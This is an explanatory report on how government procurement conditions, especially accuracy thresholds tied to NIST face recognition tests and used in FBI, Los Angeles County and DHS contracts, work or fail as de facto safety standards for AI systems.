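# Procurement accuracy thresholds as de facto safety standards for AI

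## What does it take for a purchasing condition to work as a safety standard?

An accuracy requirement is a minimum test score or maximum error rate that a system must meet under a contract, solicitation or law. A government buying artificial intelligence can set one for software that recognizes faces, flags doubtful benefit claims or transcribes speech. It can also ask the vendor to test the software on different groups of people, and reserve the right to inspect it after the sale. In many places no law sets a safety standard for such products, so a condition of purchase may be the only binding rule on how well they have to work. It may then act as a de facto safety standard.

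An accuracy threshold in a contract can fail as a safety standard. Every vendor may already exceed it, the score may come from a laboratory test of a different version of the product, or the buyer may overlook a failure because it needs the system. Judging a purchasing condition therefore requires some knowledge of how the purchase works and what the number measures. Face recognition offers the clearest examples, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested competing vendors' software for many years.

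### How a government buys AI

US federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). States, cities and other countries have their own rules, though the stages of a purchase are broadly similar. The FAR is being rewritten under an executive order of April 2025. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, first published interim texts, and agencies then adopted them for their own purchases. In *FAR Class Deviation 2026-01 Amendment 2*, Johnson (2026) told buyers at the Department of Health and Human Services to follow the interim parts instead of the codified ones. The Council issued four formal proposed rules on June 23, 2026, according to the National Law Review. A second batch includes the parts on commercial and negotiated purchases, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

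A purchase usually starts with conversations between the agency and vendors. Part 15 of the Council's *FAR Overhaul*, which covers negotiated purchases, encourages agencies to circulate draft documents and requests for information before they invite offers. Without this step, a buyer who doesn't know the market may ask for something impossible, but it also gives vendors a chance to argue a requirement down to what they already sell. The agency then issues the solicitation, the document that invites offers. It must describe the requirement, the expected contract terms and every factor that will affect the award, with the relative importance of each. *Contracting by Negotiation*, a Defense Acquisition University guide, lists software among the common uses of negotiated purchasing and reminds buyers to judge proposals on the stated factors. An agency that leaves accuracy out of the solicitation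 cannot later base the award on it.

An agency can make accuracy a mandatory requirement in the solicitation or score it as an evaluation factor. If accuracy is mandatory, an offer must meet the requirement to win. The rules define a deficiency as any part of an offer that fails a material requirement, such as one affecting price, quantity, quality or delivery. Johnson explains that a vendor cannot cure a deficiency through the minor corrections that federal buyers call clarifications, so it has to revise the offer in negotiation. If accuracy is a scored factor, the agency weighs it against price and the other factors under what the FAR calls the tradeoff approach, and a less accurate product can win if it is cheap enough.

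When an agency sets a minimum accuracy and buys the lowest-priced offer that meets its technical requirements, a vendor gains nothing by exceeding the minimum, so the minimum tends to become the target. Civilian agencies may use this method only where better performance would bring them little or no value, and they must avoid it as far as practicable for purchases that are mainly information technology services. An agency can instead require a minimum accuracy from every vendor and give credit for accuracy above it.

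After the contract is awarded, the vendor delivers the system, which must pass an acceptance test before the buyer accepts and pays for it. Acceptance is the legal act by which the government takes ownership of a product or approves a service, and ordinarily acknowledges that the delivery conforms to the contract. Off-the-shelf AI software normally counts as a commercial product. For commercial products, Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, on quality assurance, requires the government to rely on the vendor's own quality system instead of government testing before delivery, unless in-process inspection is customary in that market.

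The standard clause for commercial purchases, reprinted by the contracting website SamSearch (2026), still lets the government test what arrives and require repair or replacement at no extra price. Under the codified *12.402 Acceptance*, relying on the vendor's assurances is generally appropriate for noncomplex products. Complex products and critical uses may call for stricter checks, in which case the contracting officer must write the inspection procedure into the contract. A dedicated accuracy test therefore depends on an official thinking to include one.

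Many AI products are services that the vendor runs and updates, so a single test on delivery soon becomes out of date. A service level is a target that the vendor must keep meeting after delivery, such as a maximum monthly error rate or a minimum share of hours in operation. The closest equivalent in Part 46 is the quality assurance surveillance plan, in which the agency states what work it will monitor and how. An audit clause goes further by letting the buyer inspect the vendor's system, test it or demand records about it after award. Monitoring and auditing both take staff time, and an audit clause may have little effect if the buyer never uses it.

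If the system fails, *FAR Overhaul* Part 46 gives the contracting officer several remedies. The officer should reject a system that does not conform, but ordinarily lets the vendor correct it first, at the vendor's expense, if the schedule allows. Some contracts also let the government charge the vendor for the retest. If the vendor cannot correct a serious failure in time, the officer normally rejects the system. The officer may still accept a seriously defective system for reasons of economy or urgency, after technical staff advise that it is safe and will do its job, and in exchange for a lower price or another concession. The officer can also accept a system on condition that it is repaired later, and withhold part of the payment. A failure on the vendor's performance record can hurt it in later competitions, because agencies normally have to consider past performance.

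If the agency does not send a timely notice of rejection, the law may treat the system as accepted. After acceptance, SamSearch notes, the government keeps only limited rights, and it must use them promptly and before the item materially changes, unless the defect caused the change. The limit on material changes is awkward for software that the vendor keeps updating.

### De facto standards, regulations and certificates

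The National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995) defines a de facto standard as one that arises from uncoordinated processes in the marketplace, when a set of specifications gains enough market share to acquire authority or influence. The *Glossary* on StandardsPortal.org, a reference site on US standards, lists the QWERTY keyboard and the MS-DOS operating system as examples.

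Governments set purchasing conditions deliberately, which is why the National Research Council classes procurement standards with regulatory standards as mandatory. But a safety regulation applies to every seller of a product, whereas a procurement standard applies only to suppliers to government. A face recognition company that dislikes a city's accuracy requirement can decline to bid and keep selling to shops and stadiums. The requirement becomes a de facto standard for the wider market only if vendors build one product for all their customers or other buyers copy the clause.

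Certification means that a third party, independent of both seller and buyer, attests that a product meets specified requirements. An acceptance test is a second-party assessment, since the purchaser carries it out or requires it, and a vendor's own statement that its product conforms is a first-party declaration. A NIST score is not a certificate either. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of software on airport photographs and disclaims any endorsement of the products it names. If a contract requires a minimum score on such a test, the buyer, rather than NIST, has chosen that minimum.

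An accuracy requirement is also a performance standard, which specifies how a product must function and leaves the method to the designer. Standards writers generally like performance standards because they restrict innovation less than rules about construction do. But the vendor can then reach the required accuracy in any way the clause permits, including ways the buyer would not want.

### Two kinds of error and the match threshold

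Face recognition software scores how similar two face images are. In verification (1:1), it compares one face with one stored image to check a claimed identity, as at a passport gate. It can wrongly reject the rightful holder or accept an impostor. In identification (1:N), it compares one face with many in a database to find out who the person is. High accuracy in verification does not guarantee high accuracy in identification, because a large database offers many more chances of a close resemblance.

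Two rates describe the errors in identification. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is how often a search for someone in the database returns that person. Searches that fail to do so are misses. The false positive rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match. The two errors often harm different people. A miss at a boarding gate sends a passenger to the airline desk, while a false positive in a police search can put a stranger under suspicion.

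The false positive rate and the miss rate both depend on the match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. Raising it produces fewer false positives but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. At a threshold of zero, the software returns candidates for every search, which suits investigators who want to review a list themselves. People in the trade may also use "the threshold" to mean the accuracy requirement, which is a term in the contract rather than a setting in the software.

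The operator can change the match threshold. Grother and colleagues write that the system's owner usually starts from the vendor's recommendation, then refines it with tests or with logs from the working system. The result is imprecise because the false positive rate often varies with the demographics of the people searched and the quality of the images. In their simulation of airport boarding, they chose a threshold at which one in 3,333 searches of people not in the database would return a match. They estimate that this would produce one mismatch for about every eight flights boarded, and they treat whether that is too many as essentially a policy question.

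### A worked example

Suppose that a police force runs 10,000 searches, 2,000 of them for people in its database and 8,000 for people who are not. At a low match threshold its software has a true positive rate of 98 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. At a high one the rates are 90 percent and 0.1 percent. The figures are invented, and for simplicity a missed person is one for whom the software returns nobody. (In practice it sometimes returns the wrong person, which Grother and colleagues also count as a miss.)

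| Results of 10,000 searches | Low match threshold | High match threshold |
|---|---|---|
| In the database, found | 1,960 | 1,800 |
| In the database, missed | 40 | 200 |
| Not in the database, no match | 7,200 | 7,992 |
| Not in the database, wrongly matched | 800 | 8 |
| All right results | 9,160 | 9,792 |
| All wrong results | 840 | 208 |

If the contract requires only a true positive rate of at least 98 percent, the software fails at the high setting, where its rate is 90 percent. The vendor can then pass a retest by lowering the match threshold, without improving the software. The police find 160 more of the people they are looking for, but false matches rise from 8 to 800, or about five more for each extra person found. The share of reported matches that point to the wrong person rises from less than half a percent to 29 percent.

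A larger share of reported matches are false when fewer of the people searched are in the database, even if the software's two rates at each setting stay the same. If only 200 of the 10,000 searches concern people in the database, the low setting gives 196 right matches and 980 wrong ones, so five in six reported matches are false. The high setting gives 180 right matches and about 10 wrong ones.

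A purchasing condition is also harder to apply when it doesn't define accuracy. If "98 percent accurate" refers to the true positive rate, the low setting passes and the high one fails badly. If it refers to the share of all searches that return a correct result, the high setting does better, with 97.9 percent against 91.6 percent for the low one.

The US Government Accountability Office raised this problem about an FBI system in *Face Recognition Technology* (2016). It called a detection rate without its false positive rate an incomplete view of accuracy, because setting a system to return more matches generally raises both. A limit on false positives alone is also inadequate, because a vendor can meet it by raising the match threshold until the software hardly ever reports anyone. A sound clause names both rates, requires the vendor to reach them at the same match threshold, and keeps the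 system at that setting in use. The agency often operates the system itself, so the last requirement restrains the buyer as much as the vendor.

### Four tests of a purchasing condition

One test of a purchasing condition is whether it excludes any product on offer, which depends on how the required accuracy compares with what available products achieve. Grother and colleagues ran 29 algorithms on simulated flights of 420 passengers. With one stored photograph per passenger, the algorithms missed between 0.13 and 18.85 percent of travelers. At the match thresholds used in those simulations, a required true positive rate of 80 percent would have excluded none of the algorithms, while a requirement of 99 percent would have excluded 11. Rejected bids are the clearest evidence that a condition excluded products. A lack of rejected bids is weaker evidence that it didn't, since a vendor with a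 weak product may read the solicitation and decide not to bid.

One requirement is that someone measures performance on the system in use. International testing standards distinguish technology tests, which run software on stored images, from scenario tests, in which people walk through a laboratory copy of the real setting, and operational tests, which measure the working system. Technology tests are cheap, repeatable and good for comparing vendors. But the algorithms that companies send to NIST are prototypes from their research laboratories, and an agency may run a different version with different cameras and a larger database. In the airport study, error rates were often three times higher with 42,000 people in the database than with 420. Visits to airports in June 2019 also revealed cameras that failed to trigger, a fault that tests on stored images cannot detect. Operational tests catch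 such problems, but the tester may not know who each person really is, and measuring can disturb the result.

For a purchasing condition to work as a safety standard, failing it must have a consequence, such as a rejected delivery, a repair at the vendor's expense, a lower price or the end of the contract. An agency that already depends on a system has reasons to overlook a failure, and the federal rules give it some room to do so. If an agency has never rejected a system, it may be because the threat of rejection led the vendor to meet the condition, or because the agency never ran the test. The only way to find out which is to check the test records.

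It is hardest to establish whether the requirement changed the product or the vendor's conduct, because face recognition was improving quickly anyway. The most accurate algorithm in the airport study, from early 2021, made about a tenth of the errors of an NEC algorithm from late 2018, and Grother and colleagues link the pace of development to the industry's move to convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning model. A higher score after a new requirement is therefore weak evidence that the requirement caused the improvement. It is better evidence if a vendor repairs a fault after a buyer finds it in testing, or hands over records that it used to withhold. An agency may also get a more accurate system by choosing a different vendor. That helps the people the agency searches for or screens, but the rejected product can stay on sale to everyone else unchanged.

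## How did NIST's face recognition tests become a condition of government contracts?

The US government first tested face recognition to guide research, and buyers wrote the results into contracts only later. In the 1990s the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) backed a program called Face Recognition Technology (FERET). Its researchers collected a database of faces and ran tests to measure progress and guide further work, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. In 1993 they had only one algorithm to test, according to Jackson's *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (2007). By 1997 they were testing fully automated algorithms on sets of 3,000 images.

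NIST then started the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), which compared software from competing developers. (Jackson dates the first round to 2002, NIST to 2000.) Buyers now read the results. In 2020 Romine, the head of NIST's information technology laboratory, gave testimony to a congressional committee titled *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*. He said that the tests help the government decide where and how to use the technology, and that NIST's evaluations of face, fingerprint and iris software had guided government purchases.

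More organizations entered NIST's tests over time. NIST's *MBE-Still Report*, on a 2010 round, covers seven companies and three universities, which together made up most of the known suppliers. Sixteen organizations took part in 2013. In 2018, 39 companies and one university submitted 127 identification algorithms, and the FBI, which buys such software, supplied 26 million mugshots for the test.

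In 2017 NIST made its verification test continuous. Developers could submit an algorithm at any time, but no more than once every 120 days, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test*. Continuous updates for identification followed in the fall of 2019, according to NIST (2019).

Continuous testing made the results much easier to use in a contract. A company that missed the 2013 round had to wait until 2018 for the next big identification test, so a solicitation that required a result in the meantime would have excluded it. A newcomer can enter the continuous test at any time, and a buyer can link to a web page that NIST keeps up to date.

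In 2023 NIST split its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) into two programs. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers recognition, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other analysis of face images, such as estimating a person's age. The procedures for entering did not change, so a contract that cites FRVT and a later one that cites FRTE usually refer to the same test.

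### How a test runs

To enter the test, a developer signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). NIST publishes the results under the organization's name. A developer can withdraw without being mentioned in the report only before NIST receives its software. Entry is free and open to organizations anywhere in the world.

The developer then adapts its software to a programming interface that NIST publishes, runs it through a checking package, encrypts it and sends NIST a download link. These steps come from NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a test on video images. Because the software arrives as compiled machine code, which people cannot easily read, NIST measures its performance without learning how it works.

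According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST staff next check that the software gives the same outputs on their computers as on the developer's. They also time it, and ask the developer for a faster version if it is too slow or a repaired one if it crashes. They run the full evaluation, write the report and publish it only after the software passes these checks.

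NIST gives developers no training images, and it forbids the software to adapt to the photographs it processes during the test. The software also may not contact an outside server. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all tests for that organization and deletes the organization's reports. The limit on how often developers can submit also protects the test, because with unlimited attempts they could tune their software to NIST's photographs by trial and error.

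*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) lists the six sets of photographs that NIST had for testing identification by early 2021: frontal mugshots, profile mugshots, desktop webcam photos, visa-style portraits, and pictures from airport immigration lanes and traveler kiosks. NIST doesn't show any of them to developers, who often don't see their customers' photographs in real use either.

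NIST reports identification results in two modes, so a buyer who asks for "the NIST result" has to specify which one. In investigation mode, for searches that a person will review, the match threshold is effectively zero. With good portraits and 12 million people in the database, the best algorithms failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1 percent of searches. The other mode, for systems that run without a human reviewer, uses a higher threshold. When Grother and colleagues allowed only one in a thousand searches for people not in the database to return anyone, the two best algorithms missed between 3 and 5 percent of the people who were in it, and the rest of the leading group missed more than 8 percent.

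NIST's tests are voluntary, and a company can sell face recognition without entering them. NIST publishes results for weak and strong algorithms alike, with no pass mark for accuracy. It certifies nothing, and a company that uses its results must state that they are not an endorsement by NIST. Under the participation agreement, NIST also has no obligation to give entrants special consideration for future contracts.

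### Requiring a published result

The least demanding condition is that a vendor has entered the test. The FBI plans to impose this condition for its Next Generation Identification (NGI) system, which holds more than a billion fingerprint, face and other biometric records.

In about eighteen months, the FBI went from inviting companies to submit their algorithms to NIST for testing to requiring it. Around the start of 2025, it asked companies to submit them and said the results would inform its decisions on the software in NGI, according to Biometric Update's *FBI looking at biometric matching algorithms for NGI, issues RFI*. The FBI's *Request for Information* (2025), posted that November, repeated the invitation. In mid-2026, the FBI wrote in a third request that published NIST results will be "a requirement for all vendors interested in supplying biometric ...", according to FedScoop's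 *FBI looks to beef up its biometric matching capabilities*.

The 2026 request also asked vendors for their rates of false matches and missed matches, their response times and their plans for moving NGI's records without losing data. Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization* adds that a later notice will set a deadline for sending full working copies of the algorithms for testing. The FBI will not consider an algorithm that arrives late or doesn't run with NIST's interface by the deadline.

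The FBI expected to issue that notice before the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. A request for information is market research and does not commit the FBI to buy anything, as ID Tech Wire noted in *FBI issues third market-research RFI for biometric matching algorithms* (2026). The FBI has announced a condition but so far has not rejected any bid under it.

A requirement to publish results makes vendors take part in a public comparison but sets no minimum accuracy, so the FBI can still choose a cheaper, less accurate product. This may change little for face recognition companies, since NIST had already evaluated more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers by February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The requirement matters more for a company that has avoided the test, or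 that entered years ago and has sold newer software since.

### Requiring a rank

A buyer can also demand a place in NIST's tables. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Request for Proposals for Regional Photo System Solution* (2024) sought a system to search booking photographs. It made two ranks mandatory. The algorithm had to come from a company in the top 75 for searches of mugshots against 12 million mugshots, and in the top 50 for a test that involved webcam photos and 1.6 million people. The algorithm itself also had to have a NIST listing. (The Department called the test the FBI's, although it is NIST's.)

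How strict a top-75 cutoff is depends on how many developers the table lists. If it listed a little over 100, the cutoff would exclude about a quarter of them. A company in 74th place can also drop out without any change to its product if two competitors enter better algorithms. The ranking doesn't measure how large the gap is between 74th and 76th place.

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department took its ranks from a table that NIST labels "Investigation by Developer", so they reflect how often the software misses someone and don't account for false positives. The Department's *Solution Requirements Response Matrix* (2024), a checklist for bidders, also calls for adjustable match thresholds that label results as high, medium or low certainty, but the ranks don't indicate how many wrong people will receive a "high certainty" label.

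The wording also applies the rank to the company rather than the algorithm. Read literally, it lets a company qualify with its best algorithm and supply a different one, as long as NIST has tested and listed that one too. A tighter clause would specify the exact algorithm version and the date of the table.

Any public law enforcement agency whose own rules allow it may buy on the same terms as the county. An agency that does so buys under the county's accuracy requirement, even if it never wrote one of its own.

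### Requiring a number or citing the results

A fixed score, unlike a rank, doesn't change when new competitors enter, but it may exclude nobody after some years if the whole industry improves. Virginia requires an algorithm to achieve at least 98 percent true positives on several NIST datasets before police can use it, according to the Virginia Department of General Services (2025). Patrick Grother, who runs the NIST tests, told Route Fifty in *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can describe a face recognition algorithm's accuracy, because false matches and missed matches both matter.

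Many buyers don't make NIST's results a condition, but count good ones in a vendor's favor. When the UK's National Crime Agency sought a face recognition system, ID Tech Wire predicted in *UK crime agency seeks comprehensive facial recognition system* that vendors with algorithms "certified" by NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory would be well placed. "Certified" is an easy mistake to make, and it can lead a buyer to believe that someone has already judged the product fit for use.

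Public agencies also cite NIST to reassure the public. *Facial Recognition* (2026), a New York Police Department policy revised that February, states that NIST routinely evaluates the technology the department uses. A statement like this puts no duty on the vendor, and it would still be true if the next version of the technology performed worse.

### From the tested algorithm to the working system

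All these uses of the results rely on the algorithm in NIST's tables being similar to the one the agency will run. NIST doesn't require that, and under its agreement a submission need not be in use or on sale anywhere.

Grother and colleagues found that some algorithms made ten times fewer misses than others from the same company. One NEC algorithm processed photographs much faster than another but produced twenty times more misses. A company may have good reason to sell the faster version, since speed lowers a customer's computing costs. A buyer who checks only the company's name won't know which version it is getting. Police in Virginia must confirm with the vendor that the algorithm they use is the one that met the requirement.

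Under its 2019 guidance, NIST would list only each developer's two most recent algorithms on its main results pages, and it might never run older ones on new photographs. An agency that bought its system several years ago may therefore find no current score for the version it still uses.

The photographs matter at least as much as the version. On kiosk pictures, which were not taken for face recognition, error rates often exceeded 20 percent even for the more accurate algorithms. Many of the faces were cut off at the edge of the image or tilted down. Police might get similar pictures from a shop camera, and a score on mugshots of cooperative subjects gives little indication of how accurate the software will be on them.

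A company's rank on one set of photographs may not hold on another. In 2018 two NEC algorithms were the most accurate in NIST's large mugshot searches, and in 2021 they were still among the top five. NEC also supplied the face matching for US airport departures. But in Grother and colleagues' airport study, which used one stored picture per traveler, the better of these two algorithms came 22nd out of 29. Both missed about 1.3 percent of travelers, so even a low rank meant a fairly small error rate.

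The size of the FBI's database adds to the uncertainty. NGI holds 175 million face records, according to the bureau's 2026 request, more than 14 times the 12 million people in NIST's largest mugshot test from 2021. Grother and colleagues found that misses generally rose only slowly as the database grew to 12 million. The age of the stored photograph mattered much more, though the more accurate algorithms still had fewer misses after 18 years of aging than middling algorithms had after four. These findings are encouraging for a large database, but they don't establish what happens at 175 million records.

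Laboratory results can also make a legal requirement look easier to meet than it is. In 2007 Congress specified that the government should verify 97 percent of travelers' exits. Grother and colleagues concluded that almost all the algorithms in their airport study could meet that figure, but cautioned that a real airport might fall short for reasons outside the software. They were unsure how well their photographs represented the pairs of pictures a working system would compare.

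They suggested two ways for a border agency to get a better estimate. It can measure the working system at the airport, or give NIST or another laboratory its actual photographs and the algorithm it uses. A plan to do the latter in 2019 fell through for several reasons, including the COVID pandemic. That test would have closed much of the gap between the tested algorithm and the working one.

Because the technology was improving so fast, they also urged buyers to write regular upgrades into their contracts. Upgrades complicate any condition based on a past score, because each one replaces the version that earned the score. Los Angeles County, for instance, requires regular updates to its algorithm. An agency that wants both newer software and a dependable score has to require a new test of each important update or run its own test on its own photographs.

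### The case for relying on the tests

Vendors and buyers have good reasons to use the NIST results despite these gaps. A city police department couldn't easily assemble millions of photographs with known identities, and vendors choose the photographs behind their own figures. NIST runs every algorithm on the same images, which vendors can't see, and has no product to sell.

Although versions from one company can differ tenfold, Grother and colleagues found that the differences between companies are usually larger. A company's test record is therefore useful evidence about its products, even about a version NIST never tested, but it cannot replace a test of the version on offer.

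In Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, Ameya Bhagwat of the biometrics company Tech5 said that customers use NIST's tests as a reference when choosing large identification systems for passports, elections and civil registries. He was speaking of fingerprints, for which NIST had run no similar test in 13 years, and he called the new one highly needed. Tech5 had just done well in it, so he had an interest in saying so, but buyers may well have missed having a recent independent comparison.

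Good results also help companies market their products. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* advertised first place among US companies in eight of nine categories of matching with a threshold, and first place worldwide for side views. With so many categories to choose from, a company can often find one in which it ranks well. Still, public rankings give developers a reason to improve even where no contract requires a score, so it is hard to separate the effect of purchasing conditions from that of the rankings.

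A NIST condition may also be fairer to newcomers than the usual tests of experience. Los Angeles County required seven years in face recognition and three successful installations of the proposed software, which a new company cannot have even if its algorithm is better. In India, Biometric Update reported criticism that the terms of the national police face recognition tender made it practically impossible for local firms to compete. NIST's test is free and accepts entries from any country, so it is a much lower barrier, at least where the buyer asks only for a published result.

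### The program in late 2026

In *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, Singal (2026) reported that accuracy gaps between the leading vendors were narrowing and that vendors were competing on scale, side views and performance in real-world conditions. This weakens the case for a rank requirement, since a tiny difference in accuracy can now separate companies ranked several places apart.

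The rankings also change quickly. In *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, Singal (2026) reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, climbed the identification table in September after a strong start in verification. Its success shows how open the test is, but a high rank is not evidence that a developer has a finished product or can support one. The verification table also had new leaders that month, while differences in accuracy between demographic groups persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

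NIST has become stricter about who may enter its identification test. Since 2019, developers have had to show high accuracy in verification first. In October 2026, NIST set a new minimum verification accuracy for newcomers, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. Burt (2026), in *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow*, described this as one of several moves toward stricter testing by NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and European regulators.

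The entry rule could make the FBI's planned condition stricter than its wording suggests. A new company that isn't accurate enough in verification cannot enter the identification test, so it will have no published identification result to show the FBI. NIST would then be setting a minimum accuracy for new companies seeking a government contract, even though it wrote the rule to decide who may take its test.

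## Which errors do accuracy requirements count, and which do they leave out?

NIST reports both misses and false positives, but a buyer can write a contract that counts only one of them. In three large US purchases (a police face search system, a border database and a gunshot detector), each buyer set a percentage that the system had to reach, but many possible mistakes did not affect that percentage.

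### The FBI's 85 percent

The FBI's face search system, the Interstate Photo System, is part of NGI. Police submit a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a surveillance camera, and the software returns a ranked list of 2 to 50 candidates from a mugshot database. An officer then decides whether anyone on the list is worth investigating.

In its requirements document, the FBI specified that the system had to return a match at least 85 percent of the time when the person was in the database. Before accepting the system, the FBI ran prepared searches against 926,000 test photographs. The right person appeared somewhere on the returned list in 86 percent of those searches, according to a 2016 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress.

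The detection rate depends on the length of the candidate list. The FBI had tested only lists of 50, the longest allowed and therefore the easiest to pass with. The software gets full credit even if it ranks the right person 48th. FBI officials told GAO that they didn't know the detection rate for shorter lists, and that it would probably be lower. An official in Texas confirmed that some users ask for shorter lists. In *Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco*, Del Greco (2019) told a House committee on the FBI's behalf that the default was 20. With a margin of one point, even a small drop in the detection rate between 50 candidates and 20 would have put a default search below the requirement.

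The live database also held about 30 million photographs, some 32 times as many as the test database, and a larger database contains more lookalikes who can push the right person off the list. Grother and colleagues later found that misses rise only slowly with database size, but they were testing much newer algorithms. FBI officials defended the test, saying that its photographs were representative and that a fixed set gave them a constant baseline, because they repeat the test after every significant change to check that accuracy is no worse.

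Testing each version on the same photographs is useful because, if the photographs changed, a higher score might only mean that they had become easier. But a fixed test set can only show whether a new version beats the old one. An officer searching 30 million photographs needs to know how often the system finds the right person among them. The FBI had never measured this, although its own rules called for a yearly review of whether working systems met their users' needs.

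One FBI unit also searches face databases run by states and by the Departments of State and Defense, for which the FBI set no accuracy requirement. In 2016 the bureau's agreements with these partners covered more than 380 million photographs. Officials in Michigan and Texas said the FBI had never asked how accurate their systems were. The Justice Department, the FBI's parent, answered that the bureau had no authority over other agencies' technology and that there was value in searching every available database, whatever its accuracy. GAO agreed that the FBI could not set standards for its partners, but thought it should find out how good their systems were before relying on them.

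### The false positive limit that the FBI dropped

The same requirements document originally limited false positives to 20 percent. The FBI later decided that this limit was not relevant to a system returning 50 candidates, and never tested whether the system met it. Officials said the list gives a person leads to check and does not identify anyone. The Justice Department told GAO that the system cannot produce false positives.

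The argument has some merit. If software returns 50 candidates for every search, its false positive rate is 100 percent however good it is, so the rate is useless for comparing products. NIST also ranks software for this kind of search by its misses.

However, FBI officials also told GAO that they had designed the system to meet a specific false positive rate but had not tested whether it did. Their account implies that such a rate existed. The FBI also did not replace the abandoned limit. It could have recorded how often reviewers picked the wrong person from a list in a controlled test, or how many wrong candidates scored above a fixed match threshold. Either would have been a better measure of the risk to innocent people than the original 20 percent limit.

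GAO replied that NIST and the National Science and Technology Council, a federal coordinating body, both considered the detection and false positive rates necessary, and that the FBI could measure false positives with the photographs it already had. It also cited the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which had argued that police could bring in anyone on the list of candidates for questioning, and that a match puts pressure on a defendant to prove he is not the person the system picked. GAO softened its recommendation after the Justice Department objected. It acknowledged the department's position that detection was the main measure for a candidate list, and asked the FBI to state the false positive rate alongside the detection rate, but the department still refused.

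The FBI's main safeguard against false positives is human review. Its policy bars police from treating a candidate as a positive identification or acting on a search result alone. This reduces the harm from wrong candidates if officers follow the policy and are good at comparing faces. The accuracy requirement measures neither condition. Review cannot help with misses, because officers never see people the software left off the list.

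### How the FBI reached 99 percent

GAO recommended that the FBI test accuracy for every list length, review the live system's accuracy each year and check the accuracy of its partners' systems. The Justice Department accepted only the yearly review. The FBI then sent users a paper in which it asked whether the searches met their needs, and considered the recommendation fulfilled when nobody raised a concern. GAO disagreed in March 2017, because the paper had drawn no formal responses. In June 2019, GAO told Congress that all three recommendations were still open. By then the FBI was planning yearly tests with NIST, but not on the live system.

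Meanwhile the FBI was replacing the algorithm. Del Greco testified that an internal test in late 2017 had confirmed the 85 percent figure. The bureau then used NIST's 2018 results to choose an upgrade. The chosen algorithm had ranked the right person first in 99.12 percent of NIST's searches and among the top 50 in 99.72 percent. The FBI expected to have it running in late 2019.

NIST and the FBI used different photographs, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 86 percent. But misses fell from 14 percent to less than 1 percent, and the different photographs alone probably don't explain so large a drop. The 85 percent requirement seems to have had little to do with the improvement. A far worse algorithm than the one the FBI chose would have met it, and the FBI chose its upgrade by comparing products on NIST's results and on cost.

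GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2021) reports that the Justice Department had carried out nine priority recommendations since April 2020, including one to improve the accuracy of the FBI's face recognition. The improvement came about five years after the audit, and the original accuracy requirement gave the FBI no reason to act in that time because the system had already met it.

### A border database with two versions of one limit

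In February 2017, the Department of Homeland Security invited bids for a new biometric database to replace its aging one, IDENT. Appendix A of the solicitation, *Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology (HART)* (2017), covers both errors in face verification. HART had to accept 95 percent of people who were who they claimed to be. The appendix also limits how often HART could accept an impostor, but it gives the limit as 0.1 percent in the text and 0.010 percent in a table.

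In a million impostor attempts, the looser limit allows 1,000 successes and the tighter one allows 100. The discrepancy also affects the 95 percent requirement, because a vendor that may accept more impostors can use a lower match threshold, at which the software also recognizes more genuine travelers. The same product might therefore pass under the limit in the text and fail under the one in the table. The department can easily correct the discrepancy while bidding is open, but after delivery the vendor and the department each have a reason to prefer a different figure.

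The requirement applies only to images of sufficient quality. The department decides which images qualify, after hearing from the vendor. The exclusion protects the vendor from blame for problems it may be unable to fix, such as a badly placed camera or a scratched old photograph. But a traveler with a poor image still has to get through the checkpoint, and the requirement doesn't cover errors on that image.

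Suppose that, in a hypothetical check of 100,000 genuine travelers, the department excludes 10,000 images as too poor. The system passes if it accepts 85,500 of the remaining 90,000 travelers, or 95 percent. If it accepts only half of those with poor images, it accepts 90,500 people in all, or 90.5 percent. The system would then pass at 95 percent even though nearly one traveler in ten was sent for a manual check. Giving the department the final decision on exclusions at least prevents the vendor from discarding its own failures. A tighter clause would also limit the share of images that either side could exclude.

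The most serious omission is that Appendix A sets no separate accuracy figure for face identification, although the department projected tens of millions of these searches a year. The verification figures are no substitute, because at a false acceptance rate of 0.010 percent, or 1 in 10,000, one search of a database of a million strangers would produce about 100 wrong matches on average. To avoid this, the operator would have to raise the match threshold considerably, which would cause more misses, and the appendix sets no limit on those.

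The payment terms also gave the vendor little extra incentive to perform well at face matching. For the first phase, which covered the core system, bidders could propose an award fee, a bonus based on the buyer's judgment of their performance. Matching on several biometrics at full scale came in a later phase, which the price schedule lists at a fixed price with no award fee.

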